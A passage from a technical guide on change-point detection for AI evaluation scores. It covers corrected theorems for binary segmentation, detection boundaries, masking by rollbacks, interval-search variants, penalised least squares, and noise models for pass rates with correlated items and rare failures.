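| Number of changes the conditions allow | grows more slowly than T^(1/4) | grows more slowly than T^(1/7) |

If every level lasts for a fixed fraction of the record, T/δ is constant, so the correction changes the constants but not the rates. For the six-point fall at the midpoint of 120 batches, the localisation formula with C = 1 now gives 34 batches instead of 4. The correction weakens the guarantee without changing the algorithm's performance.

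The survey's condition on jump size is probably stricter than necessary. For a single change at the midpoint, its formula requires κ²δ to grow faster than √T × log T. Yet Cho and Kirch themselves mention that the usual condition for testing for a single change is only that κ²δ grows without limit. The correction note gives no rate for shrinking jumps because it assumes that every jump exceeds a fixed size.

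### A separate error in the same paper

Wang and colleagues report "critical errors" in Fryzlewicz's 2014 proof of Theorem 3.2, a separate result about wild binary segmentation. They give a new proof with better rates and weaker conditions, but it doesn't extend to plain binary segmentation, for which the T^(6/7) condition remains.

Readers can easily confuse the two problems because Cho and Kirch list weakened rates for both algorithms side by side. They took these rates from the correction note and from *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection* (2016), which proves consistency for a method built on wild binary segmentation. The localisation error in that theorem contains the factor (T/δ)⁴, which Cho and Kirch also list for Fryzlewicz's wild algorithm. The factor (T/δ)⁵ for plain binary segmentation comes from the correction note.

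An older erratum with a similar title, Cho and Fryzlewicz's *Errata on "Multiscale and Multilevel Technique for Consistent Segmentation"* (2013), corrects the permitted range of one constant in their 2012 paper. It leaves the bound on steepness unchanged.

### Reading the rates for a record of one year

A year of daily batches gives T = 365. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the corrected condition requires about 157 batches between changes, compared with about 84 in the 2014 paper. If every level must last that long, a year allows only one change under the corrected condition, rather than three under the original. Doubling the number of permitted changes requires a record 128 times as long under the corrected condition, compared with 16 times under the original theorem.

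Using 157 as a minimum sample size would be a mistake. Restoring the factor (log T)^(2/7) raises the figure to about 261, which is more than half the record, so even a single change would fail the condition wherever it fell. In the 120-batch examples, T^(6/7) is about 61, so a fall at the midpoint just fails the condition, although its split statistic is 11.6σ and the algorithm will almost never miss it. The changes at batches 60 and 90 in the earlier example are only 30 batches apart, yet both statistics were well above the threshold.

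A record can also satisfy the spacing rule when its shift is too small to detect reliably. Suppose the pass rate falls by 0.2 percentage points in the middle of the year. The spacing is 182 batches, more than the required 157, but the noise-free split statistic is only 0.7σ. The theorem does require a minimum jump size, κ ≥ C·T^(−ϖ), but without a value for C nobody can tell whether a particular jump meets it.

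These difficulties arise because an asymptotic condition specifies how fast the spacing must grow over a sequence of records with increasing T. A single record has one value of T and one value of δ, which could belong to a sequence that satisfies the condition or to one that violates it. The probability bound 1 − C₁/T is also hard to apply to a single record, because it depends on the constant C₁. At T = 120, the bound would be 95% if C₁ were 6, but below zero and therefore uninformative if C₁ were 150.

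The condition is more useful for understanding what happens as monitoring continues. Suppose a company releases an update every 60 days and each update shifts the score. T^(6/7) is about 157 after one year and about 403 after three, but the spacing is still 60. When a system changes at a steady pace, collecting more history therefore moves the record further from the theorem's conditions. Restricting the analysis to a recent window of fixed length keeps δ/T from shrinking, but then T no longer grows, so a theorem about growing T is of little use.

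The theorem proves that its conditions are sufficient for binary segmentation to be consistent, but not that they are necessary. The introduction to Fryzlewicz's paper describes the method as consistent only when the spacing between changes is above T^(3/4), which makes that spacing sound necessary. When changes are closer together, the algorithm fails on some arrangements but handles others with little trouble, such as two large falls in a row.

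A team that wants to know how the method performs on its own record can adapt the simulation used to set the threshold. The team adds changes of a relevant size to the simulated records at plausible dates, then counts how often the algorithm reports the right number of changes in roughly the right places. The result depends on the chosen scenarios and the noise model, but it involves no unknown constants.

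### The usual threshold is outside the theorem

The common threshold of √(2 log T), in units of σ, doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 3.1. When the spacing grows more slowly than T, the theorem requires a threshold that grows as a power of T, and √(2 log T) grows more slowly than any such power. When the spacing is a fixed fraction of T, the threshold must grow at least as fast as (log T)^p for some p greater than 1/2, but the common threshold has p equal to 1/2.

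The reason is again the strip of misplaced batches. When δ is a fixed fraction of T, the proof bounds the strip's contribution to the split statistic by an unknown constant times √(log T). A threshold that also grows as √(log T) might stay below this bound if its own constant is too small. A threshold that grows slightly faster eventually exceeds the bound, whatever the constant is. The two growth rates can't be distinguished on any single record. At T = 365, the usual threshold is 3.44σ, and the formula 1.18σ × (log T)^0.6, which the theorem would allow, gives the same value.

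The proof overstates the risk of false changes from these strips. Suppose the algorithm places the six-point fall at batch 63 instead of batch 60. The left segment then ends with three batches from the lower level. If they scored 0.74 on average, the next search would find a statistic of 3.6σ, which exceeds the 120-batch threshold of 3.09σ and produces a false change. But the algorithm is unlikely to have placed the split at batch 63 if those three batches had scored 0.74. Their average was probably above 0.77, closer to the old level than to the new one, which makes the statistic at most about 1.8σ. The proof leaves out this relationship between the strip's length and the noise, adding the largest possible value of each as if the two were unrelated.

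Following the theorem literally would be difficult anyway, since the permitted range depends on δ and κ, which the analyst doesn't know. Cho and Kirch point out that this problem is common for binary segmentation and its relatives. According to Fryzlewicz, only one rate works for every spacing that the 2014 theorem allows, and for jumps of fixed size it is T^(1/4). With the corrected limits, the same reasoning gives T^(5/14). At T = 365 and with a constant of one, the threshold is 8.2σ. Without noise, a fall at the midpoint would need to be about 2.4 percentage points to reach it, compared with 1.0 point for the usual threshold. A team using the higher threshold would miss more changes, and the guarantee would still contain unknown constants.

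A team can reasonably adopt the threshold √(2 log T), because its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as a stable record grows and Fryzlewicz's simulations of wild binary segmentation support it. However, the team cannot cite Theorem 3.1 as proof that its procedure is consistent.

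## What any method can detect, and where binary segmentation falls short

Some shifts are too small or too brief for any method to find, but binary segmentation also misses some that leave clear evidence in the scores. The *detection boundary* separates these two cases. It is the combination of jump size, duration and noise below which no method can reliably detect a change.

### Shifts that no method can find

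Suppose the mean score drops by κ, stays down for δ batches and then returns to its old value. For independent normal noise, Arias-Castro, Candès and Durand proved in 2011 that no test can tell such records from stable ones if T is large and

κ√δ / σ < √(2 log(T/δ)).

Cho and Kirch state the result under two technical conditions. The duration δ must become a vanishing fraction of T, and the left side must fall short of the right by a margin that grows, however slowly. For every test, the probability of a false alarm and the probability of missing the shift then add up to nearly one, which is hardly better than random guessing.

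The left side is the size of the drop in units of standard error, because the average of δ batches has a standard deviation of σ/√δ. The right side comes from the number of places where the drop could be. A record of T batches contains T/δ separate stretches of length δ, and their averages vary even if nothing has changed. The largest of N independent standard normal variables is close to √(2 log N) when N is large, so a drop of fewer standard errors than that doesn't stand out from the largest dip that chance would produce.

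In the running example, a five-batch dip could fall in any of 24 separate stretches. The boundary is √(2 log 24) ≈ 2.52 standard errors, which is a drop of 2.52 × 0.0283/√5 ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. This figure is only a guide for a record this short. In about one stable record in eight, at least one of the 24 stretches will average 2.52 or more standard errors below the true mean by chance, so a team could catch dips of this size only by accepting frequent false alarms.

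Wang and colleagues prove a separate boundary for locating a change. If κ√δ/σ is below √(log T) by a constant factor and T is large enough, every estimator has an expected localisation error of at least T/8 on some records, so no estimator can be consistent.

The proof uses records with a single abnormal batch, whose mean is σ√(c log T) above the rest, with c less than 1. The abnormal batch lies somewhere in the first quarter in one family of records and somewhere in the last quarter in the other. Averaged over all possible positions, each family becomes indistinguishable from stable records as T grows. The chi-square divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is 4(T^c − 1)/T, which tends to zero. For large T, therefore, no estimator can reliably tell which quarter contains the abnormal batch, and one that picks the wrong quarter is off by at least half the record.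 The convergence is slow. With c = 1/2, the divergence is 0.33 at T = 120 and 0.04 at T = 10,000.

When one batch in 120 is abnormal, √(log T) is 2.2, while the formula for temporary shifts gives 3.1. The proof shows how fast the boundary grows, but its constant is not the sharpest possible.

Even far above the boundary, no method can date a change with unlimited precision. Wang and colleagues show that the expected localisation error is at least of the order σ²/κ² batches. In the running example, this is 8 batches for a one-point fall and 2 batches for a two-point fall. In items, the bound is 0.16/κ², or 1,600 items for a one-point fall, however the team divides them into batches.

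Both κ and δ are minima over the whole record, and taking them from different changes can make the changes look harder to detect than they are. Suppose the pass rate drops by 10 points for batches 10 to 13 and later falls permanently by 1.5 points after batch 66. The smallest jump is 1.5 points and the shortest spacing is four batches, so κ√δ/σ is only 1.1. Pairing each jump with its own spacing gives 7.1 for the dip and 3.9 for the permanent fall. Cho and Kirch call this pairing *multiscale* and consider it the most general setting for judging a method. Most published guarantees use the two minima instead.

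### How batch size and duration trade off

With m independent items per batch and a pass rate of 0.80, σ is 0.4/√m. The condition for a detectable drop becomes

κ√(δm) > 0.4 × √(2 log(T/δ)).

The product δm is the number of items the team tests while the shift lasts, so five batches of 200 carry as much information about the dip as one batch of 1,000, apart from the slowly changing logarithm.

| Duration of the drop | 50 items per batch | 200 items per batch | 800 items per batch |
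|---|---|---|---|
| 1 batch | 17.5 points | 8.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 2 batches | 11.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 batches | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 batches | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 batches | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

These are the smallest drops above the boundary for a record of 120 batches. Reliable detection at a low false-alarm rate requires drops about twice as large, or larger. For a four-day shift like the GPT-4o episode, the boundary is 3.7 points with 200 items a day.

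Testing four times as many items halves the smallest detectable drop, but splitting the same items into smaller batches does not reduce it. A team that wants to catch brief failures has to test more items or choose items on which the failure has a larger effect.

### How a rollback hides a shift

Suppose a faulty update lowers the pass rate from 0.80 to 0.74 and the team rolls it back five days later, so only batches 58 to 62 are low. For this dip, κ√δ/σ is 4.7, well above the boundary of 2.5.

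Binary segmentation starts with the whole record. A split after batch 62 puts the five low batches on the left together with 57 normal ones, so the mean on the left is 0.7952 and the mean on the right is 0.80. The split statistic without noise is

√(62 × 58 / 120) × 0.0048 ≈ 0.0265,

which is only 0.94σ. No other split gives more. The threshold is 3.09σ, so the algorithm usually stops and reports no change. It searches a shorter stretch only after the first search has succeeded, so it never looks more closely at the dip. This is masking: the fall and the recovery nearly cancel in the long averages.

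The evidence is still in the scores. On batches 1 to 62 alone, the split after batch 57 compares 57 normal batches with the five low ones, and its statistic is

√(57 × 5 / 62) × 0.06 ≈ 0.129,

or 4.5σ. A team that analysed the record on the day of the rollback would probably find the fall. With five normal batches added, the largest noise-free statistic for the whole record is 3.1σ, and with ten it is 2.4σ. Each further day of normal behaviour makes the plain algorithm less likely to find the incident. In the middle of a 120-batch record, a six-point dip would have to last 19 batches before its noise-free statistic exceeded the threshold.

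Fryzlewicz gives an example of a record of 300 time points with changes at 130, 150 and 170, in which the jumps at 130 and 170 offset the one at 150. Computed over the whole record, the split statistic peaks near time 100, far from all three changes. Computed over times 101 to 200, it correctly locates the change at 150.

A simple pattern of this kind shows how much the statistic depends on the interval. If the level rises by *a* at time 130, falls by 2*a* at 150 and rises by *a* at 170, the noise-free statistic at time 150 is 2.3*a* on the whole record, 4*a* on times 101 to 200, and 6.3*a* on times 131 to 170. The last interval is the best possible because it is the longest that contains only the middle change. An evaluation stream could follow this pattern if a harness change raised scores, a faulty update then lowered them, and a fix restored the original level.

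Masking affects only some signals with several changes. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz compare two signals of 200 points with three changes each. When the changes are at 20, 100 and 180 and the middle one dominates, the first search finds it easily. When they are at 80, 100 and 120 and none dominates, the statistic peaks near 30, far from all three. In their experience, it is hard to know in advance which kind of data one has.

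### Searching shorter intervals

The usual repairs keep the split statistic, or a close relative, and change the stretches of data that the algorithm compares.

*Circular binary segmentation* is designed for levels that return to their old value. Olshen and colleagues published it in 2004 for DNA data, in which a short stretch of a chromosome may have extra or missing copies. The method joins the ends of the record into a circle, cuts it in two places, and compares the mean of the arc between the cuts with the mean of the rest. For the five-batch dip, the best arc has 5 batches inside and 115 outside, and the statistic is √(5 × 115/120) × 0.06 ≈ 0.131, or 4.6σ. There are 7,140 ways to place the two cuts, which gives noise more chances to produce a large value. The limit for a 5% false-alarm rate therefore rises from 3.1σ to roughly 4.0σ. The method works less well if the batches outside the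 arc contain other changes, because their mean then mixes several levels.

*Wild binary segmentation* makes no assumption about whether the level returns. The analyst first draws M intervals at random from the record, and the algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. In each interval, find the split with the largest statistic.
2. Take the largest of these values over all the intervals.
3. If it exceeds the threshold, record a change at that split. Otherwise stop.
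4. Discard every interval that contains batches from both sides of the new change, and repeat the search on each side with the intervals that remain.

On the five-batch dip, a draw close to batches 1 to 62 or batches 58 to 120 gives a statistic of about 4.5σ. Once the algorithm has recorded one end of the dip, the other end becomes the only change on its side and is equally easy to find. The fourth step prevents the same change from being recorded many times, at slightly different dates, from overlapping intervals.

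The wider search needs a higher threshold here too. Fang, Li and Siegmund published an approximation in 2020 for the largest statistic over all intervals and splits. For a stable record of 120 batches, this kind of calculation gives a threshold of roughly 4.4σ for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the algorithm searched every interval using the common threshold of 3.09σ, it would report a false change in most stable records.

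Fryzlewicz prefers random intervals because a fixed grid with the same number of intervals will leave some changes without a suitably short interval, and because an analyst can easily draw more. *Seeded binary segmentation*, by Kovács and colleagues, uses a fixed grid anyway, so the result doesn't depend on a random draw. The intervals come in layers, with the full record at the top and shorter, overlapping intervals in each layer below. If the length halves from one layer to the next, a record of 120 batches needs only about 120 intervals. But none of these intervals ends where the five-batch dip ends, and the best of them, batches 1 to 60, gives 3.6σ instead of 4.5σ. A denser grid reduces the loss.

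*Narrowest-over-threshold* detection, by Baranowski, Chen and Fryzlewicz, changes the second step of the wild algorithm by selecting the shortest interval whose largest statistic exceeds the threshold. A short interval is less likely to contain a second change that would distort the estimated date. With a threshold of 4.4σ and no noise, it would find the start of the dip using 36 batches, the five low ones and the 31 before them.

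*Moving sums* dispense with the recursion. At every date, the method compares the G batches before it with the G batches after it, and reports the local peaks that exceed a threshold. Everything depends on the bandwidth G:

| Bandwidth G | Statistic at the start of the five-batch, six-point dip | Statistic at a lasting two-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 batches | 3.4σ | 1.1σ |
| 15 batches | 1.9σ | 1.9σ |
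| 40 batches | 1.2σ | 3.2σ |

No single bandwidth suits both changes, so analysts usually combine several. They can also use windows of different lengths on the two sides. Forty batches before the dip and five after its start give 4.5σ. Cho and Kirch build such pairs from the Fibonacci numbers, which keeps the total computation nearly proportional to T. The same change then turns up at several bandwidths, so a pruning step has to remove the duplicates.

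*Detecting possibly frequent change-points* (Fryzlewicz, 2018) proposes Wild Binary Segmentation 2 for records with many changes close together. The method draws new intervals inside each new segment instead of relying on the intervals from the first draw that fall within it.

### The guarantee for wild binary segmentation

As stated, Theorem 3.2 of the 2014 paper requires only that κ√δ/σ exceed a constant times √(log T), which matches the detection boundary up to the constant. For jumps of fixed size, levels could therefore be as short as a multiple of log T, whereas the plain algorithm needs a spacing above T^(6/7), after Cho and Fryzlewicz's correction.

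This is the theorem whose proof Wang and colleagues had to repair. Their version keeps the main conclusions but adds a condition on the intervals:

- The noise is independent, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.
- κ√δ/σ exceeds a constant times √((log T)^(1+ξ)) for some ξ greater than zero.
- No interval is longer than a fixed multiple of δ.
- The threshold lies between a large constant times σ√(log T) and a small constant times κ√δ.
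- The number of intervals M grows faster than (T/δ) log(T/δ).

The algorithm then finds the right number of changes with probability tending to one, and places each within a constant times σ² log T/κ² batches of its true position. Here κ can be each change's own size, so the algorithm locates larger changes more precisely. The error exceeds the best possible by at most a factor of log T.

The two-step fall from the previous section, with changes after batches 55 and 65, shows why interval length matters. On the full record, the statistic is almost flat at about 10.7σ between the two changes, compared with 3.1σ on batches 1 to 65, which contain only the first change. Wild binary segmentation selects the larger value, so if it has drawn an interval close to the full record, it places its first split no more accurately than the plain algorithm would. Without a limit on interval length, the guarantee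 is much weaker, because the factor of (T/δ)⁴ that Cho and Kirch list for the localisation error also multiplies the required κ²δ/σ².

The limit on length is hard to apply because the analyst doesn't know δ, and it can also weaken the search. For the five-batch dip, a limit of 2δ would allow intervals of at most ten batches. The best of these compares five low batches with five normal ones and gives 3.4σ, compared with 4.5σ without the limit. The repaired theorem is therefore good evidence for searching short intervals, but it doesn't cover the usual practice of drawing intervals of every length.

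The theory is a poor guide to choosing M, the number of intervals to draw. Fryzlewicz's original analysis suggests at least (9T²/δ²) × log(T²/δ) draws, where T is the number of batches in the record and δ is the length of the shortest level. For a five-batch level in a record of 120, that is about 41,000 draws, although the record has only 7,140 distinct intervals.

### Fitting all the changes at once

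Masking can also be seen as a result of adding changes one at a time. *Penalised least squares* avoids this by comparing complete sets of changes. It chooses the number of changes and their positions together, so as to minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × number of changes.

With the Schwarz penalty, λ is 2σ² log T, or 9.6σ² for 120 batches. In the earlier example of a five-batch dip, without noise, a single split reduces the sum of squared errors by at most 0.94²σ² ≈ 0.9σ². This is less than the penalty, so a greedy algorithm stops. Splitting after both batch 57 and batch 62 reduces the sum by 4.64²σ² ≈ 21.6σ², which exceeds the combined penalty of 19.1σ², so a method that considers both changes together accepts them.

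The number of possible sets of changes is enormous, but an exact search needs to consider only a small part of them. Let F(t) be the lowest penalised cost for the first t batches, and suppose the last change among them comes after batch k. The batches up to k must then have the best segmentation of their own, so

F(t) = min over k < t of [ F(k) + cost of batches k + 1 to t as one level + λ ],

starting from F(0) = −λ. An algorithm called *optimal partitioning* computes F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(T), then reads the changes off backwards. Its running time is proportional to T². PELT, introduced by Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley in 2012, reaches the same minimum faster by discarding values of k that can never again be the best last change. As Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz explain, its expected running time can be proportional to T if the number of changes grows in proportion to the length of the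 record.

The guarantee is also simpler. Wang and colleagues prove the same rates as for wild binary segmentation, under the same condition on κ√δ/σ, but the analyst does not have to choose the number or length of any intervals. The only tuning parameter is λ, which should be a large enough constant times σ² log T. Fromont, Lerasle and Verzelen improved on this in 2020 by adding a term proportional to log(T/length), which makes the penalty larger for short levels. Cho and Kirch report that this penalty attains the optimal rates for both detection and localisation. The extra term has the same origin as the boundary for temporary shifts. There are more places to put a short level, so noise is more likely to resemble one somewhere in the series.

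*Efficient sparsity adaptive changepoint estimation* (2023) lists PELT, wild binary segmentation, seeded binary segmentation and narrowest-over-threshold as methods with near-optimal performance. That claim is about rates, so it doesn't determine which penalty or threshold to use on 120 batches.

### What the simulations found

Fryzlewicz tested plain and wild binary segmentation and several competitors on five signals, with 100 simulated series for each signal. Two of the signals, *teeth10* and *stairs10*, are about as long as the running example. *teeth10* switches between two levels every ten points, and *stairs10* steps up every ten points. The table gives the number of series, out of 100, in which each method found the right number of changes.

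| Signal | Plain, threshold σ̂√(2 log T) | Wild, same threshold | Wild, strengthened Schwarz criterion | PELT | Exact least squares, Lebarbier's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teeth10 | 14 | 77 | 80 | 38 | 47 |
| stairs10 | 79 | 63 | 61 | 34 | 0 |
| blocks | 39 | 38 | 46 | 8 | 51 |
| fms | 49 | 32 | 95 | 15 | 89 |
| mix | 19 | 32 | 33 | 11 | 14 |

The results on *teeth10* and *stairs10* differ as we would expect from masking. The jumps in *teeth10* alternate in direction and cancel in long averages, and the plain algorithm missed at least three changes in 49 of the series. The wild algorithm with the same threshold never missed that many. In *stairs10*, all the jumps go in the same direction and reinforce one another. The plain algorithm did better than the wild one there, because the wild algorithm's extra searches produced extra false changes, usually just one.

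The strengthened Schwarz criterion raises the penalty for each change from log T to (log T)^1.01, which at T = 120 is only an increase from 4.79 to 4.86. It gave the best overall results when combined with the wild algorithm, and Fryzlewicz recommends trying that combination first. He designed the wild algorithm and chose both its default threshold and these test signals, so the ranking deserves some caution, although the gap on *teeth10* is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

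Of the two exact methods, PELT tended to report too many changes, with at least three extra in 74 of the *blocks* series, while Lebarbier's penalty led to too few on *stairs10*. Both methods minimise their criterion exactly, so these errors must come from the criterion. An exact search protects against masking but not against a badly chosen penalty. Cho and Kirch, drawing on later experiments, likewise conclude that different algorithms do best on different signals and measures of success.

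### Scanning every interval

A record of 120 batches is short enough to check every interval, though there is good reason to check fewer in long sequences. It has 120 × 119/2 = 7,140 intervals of two or more batches, with 287,980 possible splits between them, and an ordinary laptop using stored cumulative sums can check them all in well under a second. A year of daily batches has 66,430 intervals and about 8.1 million splits, which is still manageable. The R package breakfast uses 10,000 intervals by default, and Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz note that the algorithm uses every interval when the record has no more than the number requested. With that default, wild binary segmentation involves no randomness for 120 batches.

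Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer the plain algorithm for a single stream. Its lower threshold is a better reason. A lasting fall at the midpoint reaches the plain algorithm's 5% limit of 3.1σ at 1.6 percentage points, but must be 2.3 points to reach the 4.4σ needed for a scan of every interval. The plain algorithm does worse on the five-batch dip. It nearly always misses a six-point dip, while the full scan finds it in somewhat more than half of all records and the circular method in about three-quarters. The dip must be about 7 points deep, more than twice the boundary value of 3.2, for either the full scan or the circular method to have a 90% chance of finding it.

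The full scan also reacts to single bad days. One batch about 12.5 points below normal reaches 4.4σ, whereas an isolated low score at batch 60 must be about 96 points below normal to reach the plain algorithm's threshold on the full record. If one-day outliers are common and harmless, the team can require at least two or three batches on each side of a split, but would then miss real failures that last only a day.

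A team that wants to detect both lasting falls and short incidents can run the plain search and the full scan on the same record, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. This raises both thresholds slightly and keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

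## Proportions, repeated items and rare failures

The thresholds so far are based on the assumption that a batch score is normally distributed with a known, constant standard deviation σ. A pass rate is a count divided by the number of items, so it is never exactly normal, and its standard deviation depends on the rate itself and on how the items are related. The normal approximation works well for a pass rate near 0.80 but badly for a failure that occurs once in a thousand items.

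### Bounded scores

The consistency proofs need large deviations to be about as rare as they are for a normal variable. A variable X with mean μ is *sub-Gaussian* if, for some number s and every real λ,

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2).

A normal variable satisfies this inequality with s equal to its standard deviation. The inequality implies that X lies more than x away from its mean with probability at most 2exp(−x²/2s²). Any score between 0 and 1 satisfies it with s = 1/2, whatever its distribution. Averaging m independent items divides s² by m, so a pass rate over 200 independent items has an s of at most 0.0354.

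The proof for binary segmentation uses a tail bound of this kind to control the noise, so for independent items the theory has the same form, with s in place of σ. Cho and Kirch know of no equivalent benchmarks for many changes when the noise is not independent, identically distributed and sub-Gaussian, so the independence of the items matters more than their exact distribution.

The drawback of this replacement is that s is never smaller than the standard deviation. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) shows that, for a single pass-or-fail item, the two are equal only at a pass rate of one half. The smallest valid s² for an item with pass rate p is (1 − 2p) / (2 log((1 − p)/p)). This result dates from 1998, and *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) gives a new proof of it.

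| Pass rate | σ for 200 items | Smallest valid s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0354 | 0.0354 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.0283 | 0.0329 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.0154 | 0.0276 | 1.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.0022 | 0.0190 | 8.5 |

The difference is minor at a proportion of 0.80, but at 0.999 a threshold based on s would be 8.5 times the usual one, too high for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

### Unequal batches and changing noise

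Deployment logs rarely produce batches of equal size. Suppose N₁ items lie before a split and N₂ after it, with pass rates p̂₁ and p̂₂ over all the items on each side. The weighted split statistic is

√( N₁N₂ / (N₁ + N₂) ) × |p̂₁ − p̂₂|,

which has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) at every split if the pass rate stays at p. Weighting by items instead of batches matters when the sizes differ a lot. If a log has 260 items on each weekday and 50 on each day of the weekend, the plain average of the seven daily scores has a standard deviation of 0.0139. The pass rate over all 1,400 items has one of 0.0107.

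A change in the pass rate also changes the noise. When the rate falls from 0.80 to 0.74, σ rises from 0.0283 to 0.0310. If a team keeps using the old σ, its threshold on the later batches is 2.82 true standard deviations instead of 3.09. If the fall comes at batch 60, the chance of a false second change in the later batches is then about 8% instead of about 4%. An improvement to 0.95 nearly halves σ, so the old threshold becomes 5.7 true standard deviations and the algorithm will miss small later changes. Re-estimating σ within each segment corrects both problems.

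### Fixed suites are less noisy than the binomial formula implies

The binomial value of σ assumes that the team draws new items for every batch. In a fixed suite, the difficulty of the items doesn't vary from day to day. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the model's varying answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. Only prediction noise moves the daily score of a fixed suite. If item i passes with probability pᵢ and the answers are independent,

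σ² = (1/m) × average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

If 60% of the 200 items always pass and 40% pass half the time, the average pass rate is 0.80. The first group contributes no noise, so the average variance per item is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 and σ = √(0.10/200) ≈ 0.0224. If every item had a pass rate of 0.80, the variance per item would be 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 and σ would be about 0.0283. The difference of 0.06 is the variance in pass rates between items. A team that estimates σ from successive differences and gets less than 0.0283 may therefore still have independent answers. With the smaller σ, a fall at the midpoint of the record needs to be only 1.3 percentage points to reach the threshold, instead of 1.6.

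This gain in sensitivity applies only to the questions in the suite. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a given set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

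Suppose four of the 200 items switch from always passing to always failing at batch 60. The score falls by two percentage points, and with σ = 0.0224 the split statistic is 4.9σ, so the suite score has almost certainly changed. But the fall is weak evidence that the system has become worse at similar questions, because four changed items would all move in the same direction one time in eight by chance if each were equally likely to improve or get worse. After detecting a change, a team should therefore compare each item's results before and after it, and treat the items as the sample.

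Asking each question several times reduces prediction noise. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds because the data noise remains. This limit does not apply when detecting changes on a fixed suite, where four independent answers per item halve σ.

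Lowering the model's sampling temperature, which makes its answers less random, is a poor substitute. Miller advises against it unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature, since it can change the average score as well as the noise.

### Related items

Many suites contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or several variants of one template. If every group has g items and two items in the same group have correlation ρ, the variance of the batch score is 1 + (g − 1)ρ times the binomial value. Survey statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. With 50 groups of four and ρ = 0.3, it is 1.9, so

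σ = 0.0283 × √1.9 ≈ 0.039.

The 200 items then carry as much information as about 105 independent ones. If a team keeps the binomial σ, its threshold is only 2.24 true standard deviations, and it will detect a false change in about a third of its stable 120-batch records.

Measured values vary widely. Miller compared standard errors with and without adjusting for groups on three benchmarks. The adjustment multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, though both are reading tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of the same mathematics template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Software tasks from the same code repository had a correlation of only about 0.04.

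These figures apply when an evaluator draws new groups. If the evaluator reruns the same groups every day, the difficulty shared within each group stays constant and adds no noise to the series. Correlation still inflates σ when related items succeed or fail together on a given day, for example because they share a sandbox that sometimes crashes.

The usual way to estimate the error from a single evaluation is to resample whole groups instead of single items. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, supports this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) resamples sets of six paraphrases, treating the underlying question as the independent unit. Resampling works poorly when there are few groups. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and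 never with one. To address this, Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier evaluations. A monitoring team can more easily estimate σ from its own successive batch scores. Their day-to-day variation already includes the effect of the groups, so the estimate needs no value for ρ, provided that the batches are independent of one another.

Graders add another kind of shared noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors calculated without accounting for the choice of judge model and prompt wording were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. A team can keep most of this variation out of its series by using the same judge and prompt throughout, but varying them from batch to batch adds noise that scoring more items doesn't reduce. If the judging setup alone moves the daily score with a standard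 deviation of one percentage point, σ is 0.030 with 200 items and 0.0115 with 5,000, the latter about twice the binomial value of 0.0057.

### Rare failures

Some of the behaviours that matter most are rare. Suppose a system leaks confidential data in 0.1% of items. With 200 items per batch, σ is √(0.001 × 0.999/200) ≈ 0.00224. Most batches contain no failures, so the scores are far from normally distributed.

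If the last of 120 batches contains two failures, its failure rate is 1% and the split just before it has a statistic of

√(119 × 1/120) × (0.01 − 0.001) / 0.00224 ≈ 4.0.

A normal variable exceeds its mean by that many standard deviations about 0.003% of the time. A stable system produces two or more failures in a batch about 1.75% of the time, more than 500 times as often. The first batch carries the same risk, so these two batches alone account for a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%.

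Searching shorter intervals can also produce false alarms in the middle of the record. Three failures in one batch give about 6.3σ, well above the 4.4σ threshold for scanning every interval, and about one stable record in eight contains such a batch.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* about the same problem in single evaluations. The normal formula gives a standard error of zero when every item passes. They recommend the Wilson interval, which remains valid when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. With that prior, a batch of 200 items without a failure still leaves a 5% probability that the failure rate is above 1.5%.

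### A likelihood-ratio split statistic

For pass-or-fail data, the analyst can replace the difference in means with a likelihood ratio. It compares how well two rates, one on each side of the split, explain the data with how well a single rate does. Let q̂₁ and q̂₂ be the failure rates over the N₁ items before the split and the N₂ items after it, and q̂ the rate over all of them. Define

K(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

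where a term with a factor of zero counts as zero. The statistic is

R = √( 2N₁K(q̂₁, q̂) + 2N₂K(q̂₂, q̂) ).

Walther (2021), in *Tail bounds for empirically standardized sums*, traces the use of this likelihood ratio in scanning problems to Kulldorff (1997). R behaves approximately like the absolute value of a standard normal variable when nothing has changed. It needs no separate estimate of σ, because the rates determine the noise. It also handles unequal batches and a changing variance. Binary segmentation can use R in place of C(b) with no other change to the recursion.

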